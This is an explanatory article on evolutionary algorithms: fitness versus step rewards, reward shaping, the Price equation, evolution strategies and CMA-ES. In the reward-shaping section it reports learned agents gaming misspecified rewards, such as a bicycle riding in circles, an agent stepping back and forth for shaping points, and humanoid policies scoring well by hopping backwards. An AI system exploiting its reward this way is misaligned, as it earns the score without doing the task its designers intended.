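# Evolutionary algorithms: optimising overall fitness without a detailed reward signal, and their use for open-ended AI goals

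## What is an evolutionary algorithm, and what feedback does it need?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each an overall score, called its fitness, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. Engineers have used such algorithms to design antennas and drug molecules and to control cranes and robots. They are of interest for artificial intelligence because they need only the overall score, not feedback on each step. Someone who can tell a good result from a bad one can run the algorithm without knowing which of the thousands of steps towards that result were right.

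### The basic loop

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk and can test it in a simulator. The robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The network's 1,000 weights determine which commands it gives. The list of weights is the robot's genome, which the algorithm copies and varies. The engineer generates 100 random genomes and runs a robot with each for one minute. Most of the robots twitch or fall over, but one happens to lurch forward 40 centimetres and another drags itself 25. The program records the distances, keeps the 20 best genomes and adds four copies of each, with a little random noise in every copy's weights (mutation). It may also combine the weights of two parents into one child (recombination). It then tests the new set of 100 genomes in the same way.

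In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (2015), Eiben and Smith pointed out that only two components of this loop change from one problem to another: the translation of a genome into a candidate, and the fitness function that scores it. The selection step uses only the scores. For the loop to work, similar individuals must have similar fitness. If a slightly altered copy of a good walker were no likelier to walk than a random network, one generation's scores would be no guide to the next. Eiben and Smith prefer to call these algorithms "approximizers", because a run ends with good candidates but no proof that better ones do not exist.

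Robots are one of the harder applications. An antenna's genome specifies a design that can be scored directly, but a robot is scored on its behaviour, which also depends on the floor, the starting posture and luck. Even so, in the studies that Eiben and Smith review, robots whose first movements were uncoordinated behaved efficiently after a few hundred generations.

### Fitness is not reward

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error during its own lifetime. In the standard formulation, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out, the agent at each time step $t$ observes its state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. It tries to find the policy with the largest expected total

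$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 3,000 actions in its minute and receives 3,000 rewards. Fitness is one number for the lot, and it goes to the selection step. The robot itself need not have any means of receiving it.

Step-by-step rewards and a single fitness score can carry the same information. If the engineer rewards the robot at every step for the centimetres it has just gained, then (with $\gamma = 1$) the rewards add up to its distance at the end of the minute. They differ in when the information arrives and how the algorithm uses it.

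Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) contains two versions of a task for a four-legged walker. In the dense version, the reward is proportional to the robot's displacement in the right direction, so nearly every movement raises or lowers the reward. In the sparse version, the robot gets 1 point once it passes a line 5 units away, and a robot that collapses at the start gets the same zero as one that stops just short. When the learner does get a point, it has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. Aubret and colleagues explain that this is slow because the learner must pass the reward back along the whole sequence of actions before the early ones get any credit.

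An evolutionary algorithm avoids that problem by crediting the genome as a whole instead of judging each action, but it still needs candidates' scores to differ. Under the 5-unit rule, every robot in the first generation would probably score zero, so selection couldn't distinguish between them. Scoring by distance in centimetres works better because a robot that scores 40 ranks above one that scores 25.

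Reinforcement learning can also work with a single final score, so evolution is not the only way to learn from coarse feedback. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when language models are trained from human feedback, the reward normally comes once, at the end of the text, and that the method works partly because this reward is informative and accurate. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent robot-learning projects that likewise reward only the outcome. Reinforcement learning tries to work out how much each action contributed to the score, while evolution uses only the total and usually needs more trials as a result.

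### Reward shaping and its troubles

When a sparse reward is too hard to learn from, designers often add intermediate rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward shaping as an auxiliary signal, added to the task reward, that speeds up learning while success is still judged by the original objective.

In practice there may be many such signals. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) lists those used for a standard simulated version of Spot, a commercial four-legged robot. The robot is rewarded for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, moving diagonal pairs of feet together and lifting each foot to a target height. It is penalised for uneven swing times, slipping feet and a tilted body. Somebody must choose a weight for each term. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026)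 records dozens of experiments in tuning such weights. One run reached a mean reward of 153.0 with a velocity error of 0.266. Heavier weights on following the commanded velocity raised the reward to 174.1, but the robot followed the command less accurately, with an error of 0.282. A stability penalty helped up to a weight of −10 but did harm at −12.

The labour of writing reward functions is a weaker objection than it used to be. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares systems in which a language model writes the reward function, trains a policy on it and revises it. It reports that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. The other objection, unintended shortcuts, still applies. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that every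 reward term creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign or a forgotten failure condition can produce high reward without success.

The classic case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded their agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto illustrate the mistake with an example in which an agent loses 1 point for each step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can keep gaining points by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

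Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to prevent this. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted extra rewards sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the final state has zero potential, this sum depends only on the starting state, so actions cannot change it and the best policy stays the best. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding the same distance towards it. But someone still has to think of a useful $\Phi$, and many terms in a walking reward do not have this form. Bahrpeyma adds that the classical guarantee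 covers fixed signals, whereas in current systems both the learner and the guidance change during training.

Potentials also do not correct faults in the task reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward on simulated humanoid walking and crawling, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are few, but others would probably agree. Hand-written controllers reached comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Replacing the reward with a single fitness score would not fix this either. Distance covered in a minute has fewer terms to get wrong, but a robot could still score well by somersaulting across the floor.

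### Learning within a lifetime, selection across lifetimes

The robot in the first example keeps the same weights for its whole minute. It could instead start with the weights in its genome and use rewards to adjust them as it moves. This would add an inner loop of learning within each lifetime to the outer loop of selection across lifetimes, in which genomes would still survive based on distance.

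The genome might contain the inner loop's reward function itself, instead of the inner loop always rewarding distance. It could set how many points the robot gets for lifting a foot, or for a sensor reading it failed to predict. Selection would keep the reward functions of robots that ended up walking far. The engineer would write the fitness function and leave the rewards to evolution. The engineer can also choose whether a child inherits what its parent learned. Eiben and Smith note that software can write learned traits directly into the genome, which natural evolution cannot do.

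### Origins

The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The first attempt was unlikely to be right, so the experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than natural evolution, since an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a mutation to fix it. He also recognised that rewards and punishments alone teach a learner little, because the amount of information they carry cannot exceed the number given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and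 was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted another way to communicate with the machine, such as a language for giving it orders.

The first evolution strategy ran without a computer. In 1964 three students in Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, were trying to find the shape of least drag for a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. They already knew the answer was a flat plate, which made it a fair test. When they adjusted one joint at a time, the plate got stuck in an S-shape. Rechenberg then suggested making small random changes to the joints and keeping them only if the drag fell. Rechenberg (2000) reports that the plate was practically flat after 200 to 300 generations. Critics remained unconvinced, so he changed the direction of the airflow and continued the experiment.

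John Holland, at the University of Michigan, started from a general theory of adaptation. His genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s and were formalised in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, emphasised recombination. In Holland's view, a good individual consists of building blocks, sets of traits that contribute to its fitness, and crossing two parents tests their blocks in new combinations. *Adaptive Computation*, a review of Holland's legacy, explains that the algorithm keeps no record of what each block contributes. Holland argued that the changing make-up of the population records this implicitly, but the review acknowledges that how far this governs adaptive systems is controversial. The several schools merged in the 1990s under the name evolutionary computation.

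### Intrinsic motivation and the larger hope

Some proposals are more ambitious than engineering tasks such as evolving a walking controller, and concern agents that would want things without anyone having specified those wants. The relevant term from psychology is intrinsic motivation, which Aubret and colleagues, adopting an existing definition, describe as doing something for its inherent satisfaction rather than for positive feedback from outside. For example, a pupil might do mathematics homework because it is interesting rather than to get a good grade. The counterpart in an artificial agent is an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own observations and internal state instead of its success at the designer's task. Programmers commonly add this to the extrinsic reward for the task, as $r = \alpha r_{\text{int}} + \beta r_{\text{ext}}$, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that they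 choose.

The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is not quite settled. Aubret and colleagues count hunger as internal but extrinsic, because the purpose of eating is to get food. Work on evolved agents needs a broader definition of intrinsic motivation that includes lasting tendencies to seek safety or energy as well as novelty and skill, because selection could produce all of these. Aubret and colleagues report the argument of Singh and colleagues (2010) that curiosity brings an animal no immediate advantage but leads to skills that do, so selection for survival can favour animals that explore for the sake of exploring.

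*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) makes the broadest case for leaving such things to an automatic process. Clune proposes that researchers build an "AI-generating algorithm" rather than invent the components of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. The algorithm would learn the network architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments, including the reward function that defines success in each environment. Clune lists intrinsic motivation among the components it might discover. He argues from the history of machine learning, where learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones, and from natural evolution, which he calls an "existence proof" because it produced general intelligence. That does not show that researchers could run such a process with the computation they have, and Clune grants that nature used unfathomable amounts. The outer loop in his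 scheme could also use an optimiser that is not evolutionary.

Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, see a fundamental gap between an agent designed or instructed to do a task and one that can find its own goals. They propose that agents first acquire the capacity to survive and reproduce, then explore and learn under intrinsic rewards, and only then take on tasks for people, who would guide them with social rewards much as one trains an animal or educates a child. They suggest that this order might also spare programmers from spelling out common sense, such as not destroying oneself or not doing what others hate. They admit that the plan may look like a daydream, and count on neuroscience and faster machines to shorten a process that took evolution millions of years.

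Both proposals still use a measure of success. In the robot experiments that Doya and Taniguchi describe, the experimenters chose to make a robot's chance of contributing to the next generation proportional to its battery level. For software agents, Doya and Taniguchi define survival as continued use and reproduction as the spread of copies, so whoever uses and copies the software decides which agents succeed. Even in simulated worlds without a written fitness function, the rules about energy, space and death determine which candidates leave descendants.

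Clune regards the choice of measure as one of the key questions for the whole programme, and thinks selecting for intelligence itself would fail. He uses Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's example of breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test could not guide selection until something with roughly the mind of a child already existed. Clune thinks it is worse if scores improve with each generation but lead the search in the wrong direction, so that it ends far from what its designers wanted.

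## How does one score per candidate improve a whole population?

Suppose the score rises with progress towards the goal, as distance in centimetres does for the walking robot. The algorithm still has only one number for a genome of 1,000 weights, which is not enough to identify the weights responsible for the score. The missing information comes from comparing candidates. If robots with a large value of some weight tend to walk farther than robots with a small one, copying the far walkers raises the average value of that weight in the next generation, even if nobody knows what the weight does.

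### The steps of a genetic algorithm

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) evolved a neural network with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk fast without wasting energy. They used a population of 12,501 and ran it for 1,000 generations.

A run like this starts with a population of random genomes, which supplies the differences that selection needs. If all 100 robots in the earlier example had the same weights, any difference in their distances would be luck, and copying the winners would change nothing.

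Evaluation gives each genome its score. The humanoid simulator is partly random, so a good walker sometimes falls and a bad one sometimes scores well. The algorithm therefore averaged five trials for each individual, or about 62.5 million trials over the whole run. At the end, Lehman and colleagues tested the 20 top scorers another 100 times each. This was sensible because the best of thousands of noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

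Selection determines how many children each candidate leaves. Truncation selection ranks the candidates by score and keeps a fixed share from the top, 20% in the robot example and 5% for the humanoid. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, lets the best of them reproduce, and repeats the draw until the next generation is full. With 100 tournaments of two robots each, the best robot enters two on average and wins both, while a middling robot wins about one, so the population changes slowly. With ten robots in each tournament, the best wins about ten, and its descendants take over within a few generations. That is risky if all the early candidates are poor, because the population loses the variety it needs to find something better. Many genetic algorithms also carry the best one or two candidates into the next generation unchanged (elitism), so that mutation cannot destroy the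 best genome found so far.

Selection alone only makes copies, and would eventually fill the population with one of the original random genomes. Mutation adds values that the first generation did not contain, but its size matters. The humanoid algorithm mutated the weights by adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00224. Larger noise made evolution unstable, because too few children walked as well as their parents.

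Crossover, or recombination, can give a child the good front-leg weights of one robot and the good back-leg weights of another. With mutation alone, the two improvements would have to arise one after the other in a single line of descent. But crossover only helps if the parts still work in the child. Two neural networks may use different neurons for the same job, so a child with half of each may do that job badly. Researchers disagree about how much crossover adds, and the humanoid algorithm did not use it.

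### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a formula for what one round of selection and reproduction does to the average of any trait. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The trait $z$ can be anything measurable, such as one network weight or the height to which a robot lifts its feet. The number $w$ is how many members of the next generation come from a given candidate, including the candidate itself if it survives. Biologists call $w$ fitness, but in an evolutionary algorithm it is distinct from the fitness score, which the selection step uses to determine $w$. The average of $w$, written $\bar w$, is 1 if the population stays the same size. On the left, $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance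 $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$, and it is positive if candidates with high values of the trait leave more descendants. In the last term, $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of a candidate's descendants minus the candidate's own value, and $\operatorname{E}$ denotes an average over the parents.

To prove this, suppose the descendants of a candidate with trait $z$ have the trait $z+\Delta z$ on average. The next generation's average is then $\operatorname{E}(w(z+\Delta z))/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ and multiplying by $\bar w$ gives $\operatorname{E}(wz)-\bar w\bar z+\operatorname{E}(w\Delta z)$, where the first two terms are the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

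For example, four robots might lift their feet 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies, because those that lift their feet higher walk farther. The average lift is 2.5 centimetres and the average of $wz$ is $(0+2+3+8)/4 = 3.25$, so the covariance is 0.75. If the copies are exact, the next generation lifts its feet 3.25 centimetres on average, an increase equal to the covariance. If mutation lowers each child's lift by 0.1 on average, the last term is −0.1 and the increase is 0.65.

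Frank puts everything other than selection into that last term, which for a genetic algorithm means mutation and crossover. Mutation noise with a mean of zero does not shift the average value of a weight, but it usually lowers the average distance walked, because most random changes to a good walker make it worse. The last term is therefore usually negative when $z$ is the distance, and progress stops when mutation undoes as much in each generation as selection gains.

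The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a line fitted to $w$ against $z$. For the four robots, that is $1.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75$. Selection therefore cannot change the average of a trait that is the same in every candidate or uncorrelated with success.

This is how the algorithm assigns credit without tracing how each weight affected the score. Each of the 1,000 weights has its own covariance with the same 100 scores, so one round of tests is enough to adjust them all. The engineer does not need to calculate these covariances, because copying the winners adjusts the weights in the same way.

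However, *The Mathematics of Evolution*, a 2022 paper on the Price equation, notes that a trait that covaries with fitness may cause high fitness, result from it, or merely share a cause with it. Suppose each of the four robots has an extra weight that is connected to nothing. Their numbers of copies differ from the average by −1, 0, 0 and 1, so selection changes the average of the useless weight by a quarter of the difference between the fourth robot's value and the first's. The average stays the same only if those two robots have the same value. Such accidental changes mostly average out in a large population, but not in a population of four.

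Frank quotes two critics of the equation, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, but argues that it is valuable because it separates selection from everything else. Both points seem right. The equation explains how a single score can move 1,000 weights in useful directions, but only for one generation at a time. To predict whether a run will ever produce a good walker, the engineer would also need the covariances in later generations, which the equation does not supply.

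### The evolution-strategy update

A genetic algorithm uses covariance implicitly. The evolution strategy of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, calculates it. Instead of a stock of individuals, it keeps one list of parameters, $\theta$. In each generation it makes $n$ altered copies $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$, where the entries of $\epsilon_i$ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations. It tests each copy, records the score $F_i$, and moves $\theta$ by

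$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. Perturbations that led to high scores pull $\theta$ towards them more strongly than the others do.

This formula estimates a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The quantity is the average score of the perturbed copies, $J(\theta)=\operatorname{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]$. To see why, write $x=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ for a perturbed copy and $p_\theta(x)$ for its probability density, which is proportional to $\exp(-|x-\theta|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Then

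$$J(\theta)=\int F(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

Moving $\theta$ does not change the score of any particular $x$. It only changes how likely the algorithm is to draw that $x$, so the derivative applies to the density alone:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x)\,\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma^2}=p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Putting this back into the integral gives

$$\nabla_\theta\operatorname{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\operatorname{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon].$$

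The update replaces the average on the right with an average over the $n$ tested copies. Since $\epsilon$ has an average of zero, the right-hand side is also the covariance of the score with the perturbation, divided by $\sigma$. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) therefore treats natural selection and evolution strategies as cases of one rule, in which the change in the parameters is their covariance matrix times the slope of performance.

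This argument doesn't use a derivative of $F$, so the score can jump, as it does when a tiny change in a weight makes the robot choose a different action. Salimans and colleagues describe $J$ as a blurred version of the original score, and the blurring removes the jumps. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and a candidate scores 1 if a certain weight exceeds 5, and 0 otherwise. The slope of this score is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. But the average score over perturbed copies is the probability that the weight exceeds 5, which rises smoothly from 16% when the unperturbed weight $\theta$ is 4 to 31% when it is 4.5. When $\theta=0$, only about one copy in 3.5 million exceeds 5, so the gradient still exists but is too small to detect with any practical number of copies.

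### Why a larger population gives better credit

Consider a candidate with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, starting at zero. Its score equals $x$, and $y$ is irrelevant. With $\sigma=1$, the algorithm tries four perturbations:

| Perturbation $(x,y)$ | Score | Score × perturbation |
|---|---:|---:|
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | $(1,1)$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | −1 | $(1,1)$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | 1 | $(1,-1)$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | −1 | $(1,-1)$ |

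After the first two tests, the average of the last column is $(1,1)$, so $y$ gets as much credit as $x$. This is unavoidable with only those two tests, because both parameters rose in the good candidate and fell in the bad one. In the other two tests, the parameters don't rise and fall together. The average of all four is $(1,0)$, which gives the right credit to $x$ and none to $y$.

Real perturbations are random, so they cancel only approximately. With the same score and $n$ random copies, the credit to $x$ averages 1, while the credit to $y$ averages 0 with a typical error of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for 100 copies and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger population therefore gives more accurate credit, but cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tests. Small steps also help, because the errors of successive generations point in different directions and partly cancel. Each additional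 irrelevant parameter adds its own error, which is one reason to expect large networks to need more search.

### Mirrored pairs and ranks

Much of the error can come from a large amount shared by all the scores. If every candidate in the example got an extra 1,000 points, the true gradient would be the same, but the algorithm would multiply every perturbation by about 1,000. With 100 random copies, the typical error in each parameter's estimated slope would be about 100, while the true slope is 1. Subtracting the unperturbed candidate's score from all the others removes this problem. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the estimates with and without this subtraction differ only by random noise, which vanishes as the population grows.

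Mirrored sampling achieves the same thing by testing each perturbation together with its opposite. The update then depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma}\operatorname{E}\big[(F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\theta-\sigma\epsilon))\,\epsilon\big].$$

Any constant added to both scores cancels, but mirroring doesn't remove the credit given to the irrelevant parameter $y$. The perturbations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are already a mirrored pair, and they gave $y$ full credit. Only perturbations in other directions can correct this error.

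Rank-based scoring limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose four robots walk 30, 40, 50 and 5,000 centimetres, the last because of a fault in the simulator. With raw distances, the next update would depend almost entirely on the fourth robot. If the algorithm replaces the distances with evenly spaced values according to rank, the fourth robot still counts most, but it leads the third by no more than the third leads the second. Salimans and colleagues found that ranking also made their algorithm less likely to settle on a poor solution early in training. However, a robot that takes the first real step of the run gets no more credit than one that beats the others by a millimetre. The update also no longer exactly follows the gradient of the average score.

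Ranks also help when the goal is hard to put into numbers. A person can watch a set of robots walk and sort them from best to worst, even if they can't say how much better one walk is than another. The algorithm needs only that order. Tournament selection needs even less, since the judge only has to pick a winner from each small group.

Neither device is essential. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) left out both in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, where they fine-tuned language models with just 30 candidates per generation. They merely rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

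### Learning the shape of the search

The evolution strategy described so far perturbs each parameter independently and by the same typical amount, so its candidates form a round cloud around $\theta$. This works badly if the good solutions lie along a narrow ridge. For example, a robot might walk better with a longer stride and slower leg movements, but fall if only one of them changes. Most candidates then land off the ridge. Shrinking the cloud keeps them on it, but slows progress along the ridge.

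The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, learns to stretch and turn its cloud to fit. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how. In each generation the algorithm draws candidates from

$$m+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C),$$

where $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size and $C$ a covariance matrix that sets its shape. The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best of them, typically the top half, with the largest weights for the highest ranks. Then it updates the shape. In its simplest form, the rule is

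$$C\leftarrow(1-c)\,C+c\sum_i w_i\,y_i y_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where $y_i$ is the step from the old centre to the $i$th best candidate, in units of $\sigma$, $w_i$ is that candidate's weight, and $c$ sets the speed of learning. If the successful steps combined a longer stride with slower movements, the next cloud will contain more steps of that kind.

It matters that the algorithm measures these steps from the old centre. Hansen demonstrates this on a plain slope with 150 candidates, of which the best 50 survive. Steps measured from the old centre stretch the cloud uphill. If the algorithm instead measures how far the survivors spread around their own average, the cloud shrinks in the direction it should be moving, and the search can stall before it reaches the top. CMA-ES is designed to avoid this loss of variation, which Frank (2025) compares with biology, where strong selection uses up the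 variation needed for further change in the same direction.

A separate rule controls the overall step size, $\sigma$. The algorithm adds up the recent movements of the centre, giving older ones less weight, and compares the length of this path with the length expected under random selection. A longer path means that successive steps point the same way and could be replaced by fewer, larger ones, so the algorithm increases $\sigma$. If the steps cancel out, the path is shorter and the algorithm decreases $\sigma$.

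When the score is a quadratic function of the parameters, the cloud's ideal shape is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the landscape curves in each direction. If the landscape curves 10,000 times as sharply across a ridge as along it, the cloud should be 100 times as long as it is wide. For the algorithm, searching the ridge is then equivalent to searching a round hill. Hansen reports that adapting the cloud's shape can cut the number of tests by orders of magnitude on such badly scaled problems.

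For a long time the evidence for this was mostly experimental. *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies* (2018) proves that on quadratic landscapes the covariance of the winning candidates approaches the inverse Hessian, up to a constant factor, as the population grows without limit. According to *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (2025), a related algorithm, HE-ES, was the first with a full proof that learning the landscape's shape helps. On quadratic problems its speed depends on the number of parameters but not on how stretched the landscape is.

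Few guarantees extend to landscapes with several peaks. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, proved one for a simpler strategy that adapts the size of its cloud but not its shape. If the strategy starts close enough to a smooth local optimum with a small enough cloud, then with high probability its distance from that optimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation. That optimum need not be the best one in the landscape, so the theorem also shows that the algorithm can settle on a worse solution.

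Learning the shape also takes memory and time. For the humanoid's 167,000 weights, the matrix $C$ would have about 14 billion distinct entries. Learning time grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and relying on too little history can harm the search. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026), a variant that rebuilds the cloud from its recent history worked much like the standard algorithm on a 30-parameter problem with a history window of 60. With a window of 10, the candidates collapsed into a few directions and the search converged poorly. CMA-ES has been most successful with small and medium numbers of parameters. Salimans and colleagues used a round cloud of fixed size for their neural networks.

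### The average score of a cloud

Because the cloud of perturbed copies cannot shrink, the candidate with the highest score of its own may do badly on the algorithm's objective, $J(\theta)$, which is the average score of the copies. Suppose one setting of a weight scores 10 within a tenth of $\sigma$ on either side and zero beyond. About 8% of the copies centred there would land inside that range, for an average of 0.8. Another setting scores 6 within two $\sigma$ on either side and zero beyond. Its copies average 5.7, so the evolution strategy favours it. A genetic algorithm that keeps its best individual unchanged would keep the setting that scores 10.

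Lehman and colleagues drew several two-dimensional landscapes to show the effect. One is a hill whose summit has been replaced by a hole where the score is zero. With $\sigma=0.16$, the evolution strategy places its centre in the middle of the hole, because most of the copies then land on the high ring around it. The centre itself scores zero, so using it as the final answer gives a candidate that scores nothing. With $\sigma=0.002$, the cloud of copies settles at the edge of the hole, much as an ordinary gradient method would. On another landscape, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows, and a wide cloud stops partway because too many copies would fall off the sides if it went further.

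A wide cloud can also be an advantage. With $\sigma=0.18$, the cloud crossed a gap where every score was zero, because some copies landed on the far side and scored higher there. When Lehman and colleagues removed the high ground beyond the gap, the cloud stayed where it was. A gradient method with momentum, which keeps moving in its recent direction, also crossed the gap, but it went over the edge even when there was no high ground on the other side.

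The humanoid experiment tested whether this preference for tolerant solutions carries over to large networks. Lehman and colleagues trained networks with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, until each reached a score of about 6,000. They then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each network and compared the median copy with the original. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The main test could have favoured them because it used $\sigma=0.02$, the perturbation size on which the evolution strategy had trained. But the genetic algorithm's networks were also more fragile under perturbations the size of the mutations they had evolved with, about a ninth as large.

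The TRPO networks were in turn more robust than those of the genetic algorithm. TRPO never perturbs the weights, so averaging over perturbed copies of a network cannot be the only source of robustness. Adding noise to a robot's weights is also different from changing its environment, for example by making the floor slippery. Lehman and colleagues suggest that networks which tolerate altered weights may also cope better with a noisy environment or an unfamiliar opponent, but they did not test this.

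## How much search does it take to replace detailed feedback?

An evolutionary algorithm can adjust 1,000 weights using only one score per candidate, but it needs extra trials to make up for the lack of detailed feedback. The number of extra trials depends mainly on the scoring rule, and can be modest or impractically large.

### Information per selection

Suppose 30 robots each walk for a minute and the engineer keeps only the best one. There are 30 possible choices, so the selection conveys at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each robot walked for an hour, the limit would still be 4.9 bits.

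A full ranking carries more information. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) calculates an upper limit on what an algorithm can learn from comparisons by counting the possible orders of the candidates. Thirty robots can finish in 30! orders, so ranking them provides at most about 108 bits. Keeping the best 20 of 100, as in the first walking example, provides up to 69 bits per generation. If only one setting of the 1,000 weights worked, and each weight could take 256 values, specifying that setting would take 8,000 bits, or at least 116 generations of selection. But many different genomes produce robots that walk well. If one random genome in a million does, 20 bits are enough in principle to find one.

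Step-by-step rewards can supply far more information. At 50 actions a second, the 30 robots receive 90,000 rewards in their one-minute trials, so even one bit per reward would make 90,000 bits. Much of this is repetition, since a robot lying on its back may get the same reward 3,000 times. Still, a longer trial brings more rewards but no more fitness scores.

All these figures are upper limits. In practice, luck and tied scores reduce them.

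### Three problems with the same answer

Theorists have calculated how many trials the simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, needs on some artificial problems. It has one parent, a string of $n$ bits. Each round, it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. In the three problems below, the best string is all ones, and only the scoring rule differs. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (Doerr, Doerr and Yang, 2018) reviews the results for OneMax and the needle, and *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020) gives the result for LeadingOnes.

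| Problem | Score of a string | Expected trials | For $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OneMax | number of ones | $en\ln n$, plus or minus a term of order $n$ | about 1,250 |
| LeadingOnes | number of ones before the first zero | $\frac{e-1}{2}n^2\approx 0.86n^2$, plus or minus a term of order $n$ | about 8,600 |
| Needle in a haystack | 1 if all bits are ones, otherwise 0 | about $1.58\times 2^n$ | about $2\times10^{30}$ |

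On OneMax, a copy of a string with $k$ zeros improves on it if it flips one of those zeros and nothing else. This happens with probability at least $k/(en)$, so an improvement takes at most $en/k$ trials on average. Adding up these waits from $k=n$ down to 1 gives roughly $en\ln n$. With 100 bits, an improvement takes about 4 trials when half the bits are wrong, and the last one takes about 270. The figure of 1,250 trials for 100 bits is only this leading term, so the true average could differ by a couple of hundred.

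On LeadingOnes, if the first $i$ bits are ones, the copy has to flip bit $i+1$ without changing any earlier bit to improve the score. This takes between 100 and 270 trials on average, depending on $i$. The later bits do not affect the score yet, so they remain random, and half the time the next bit is already a one. The algorithm therefore has to wait only about 50 times, for an average of 170 trials each.

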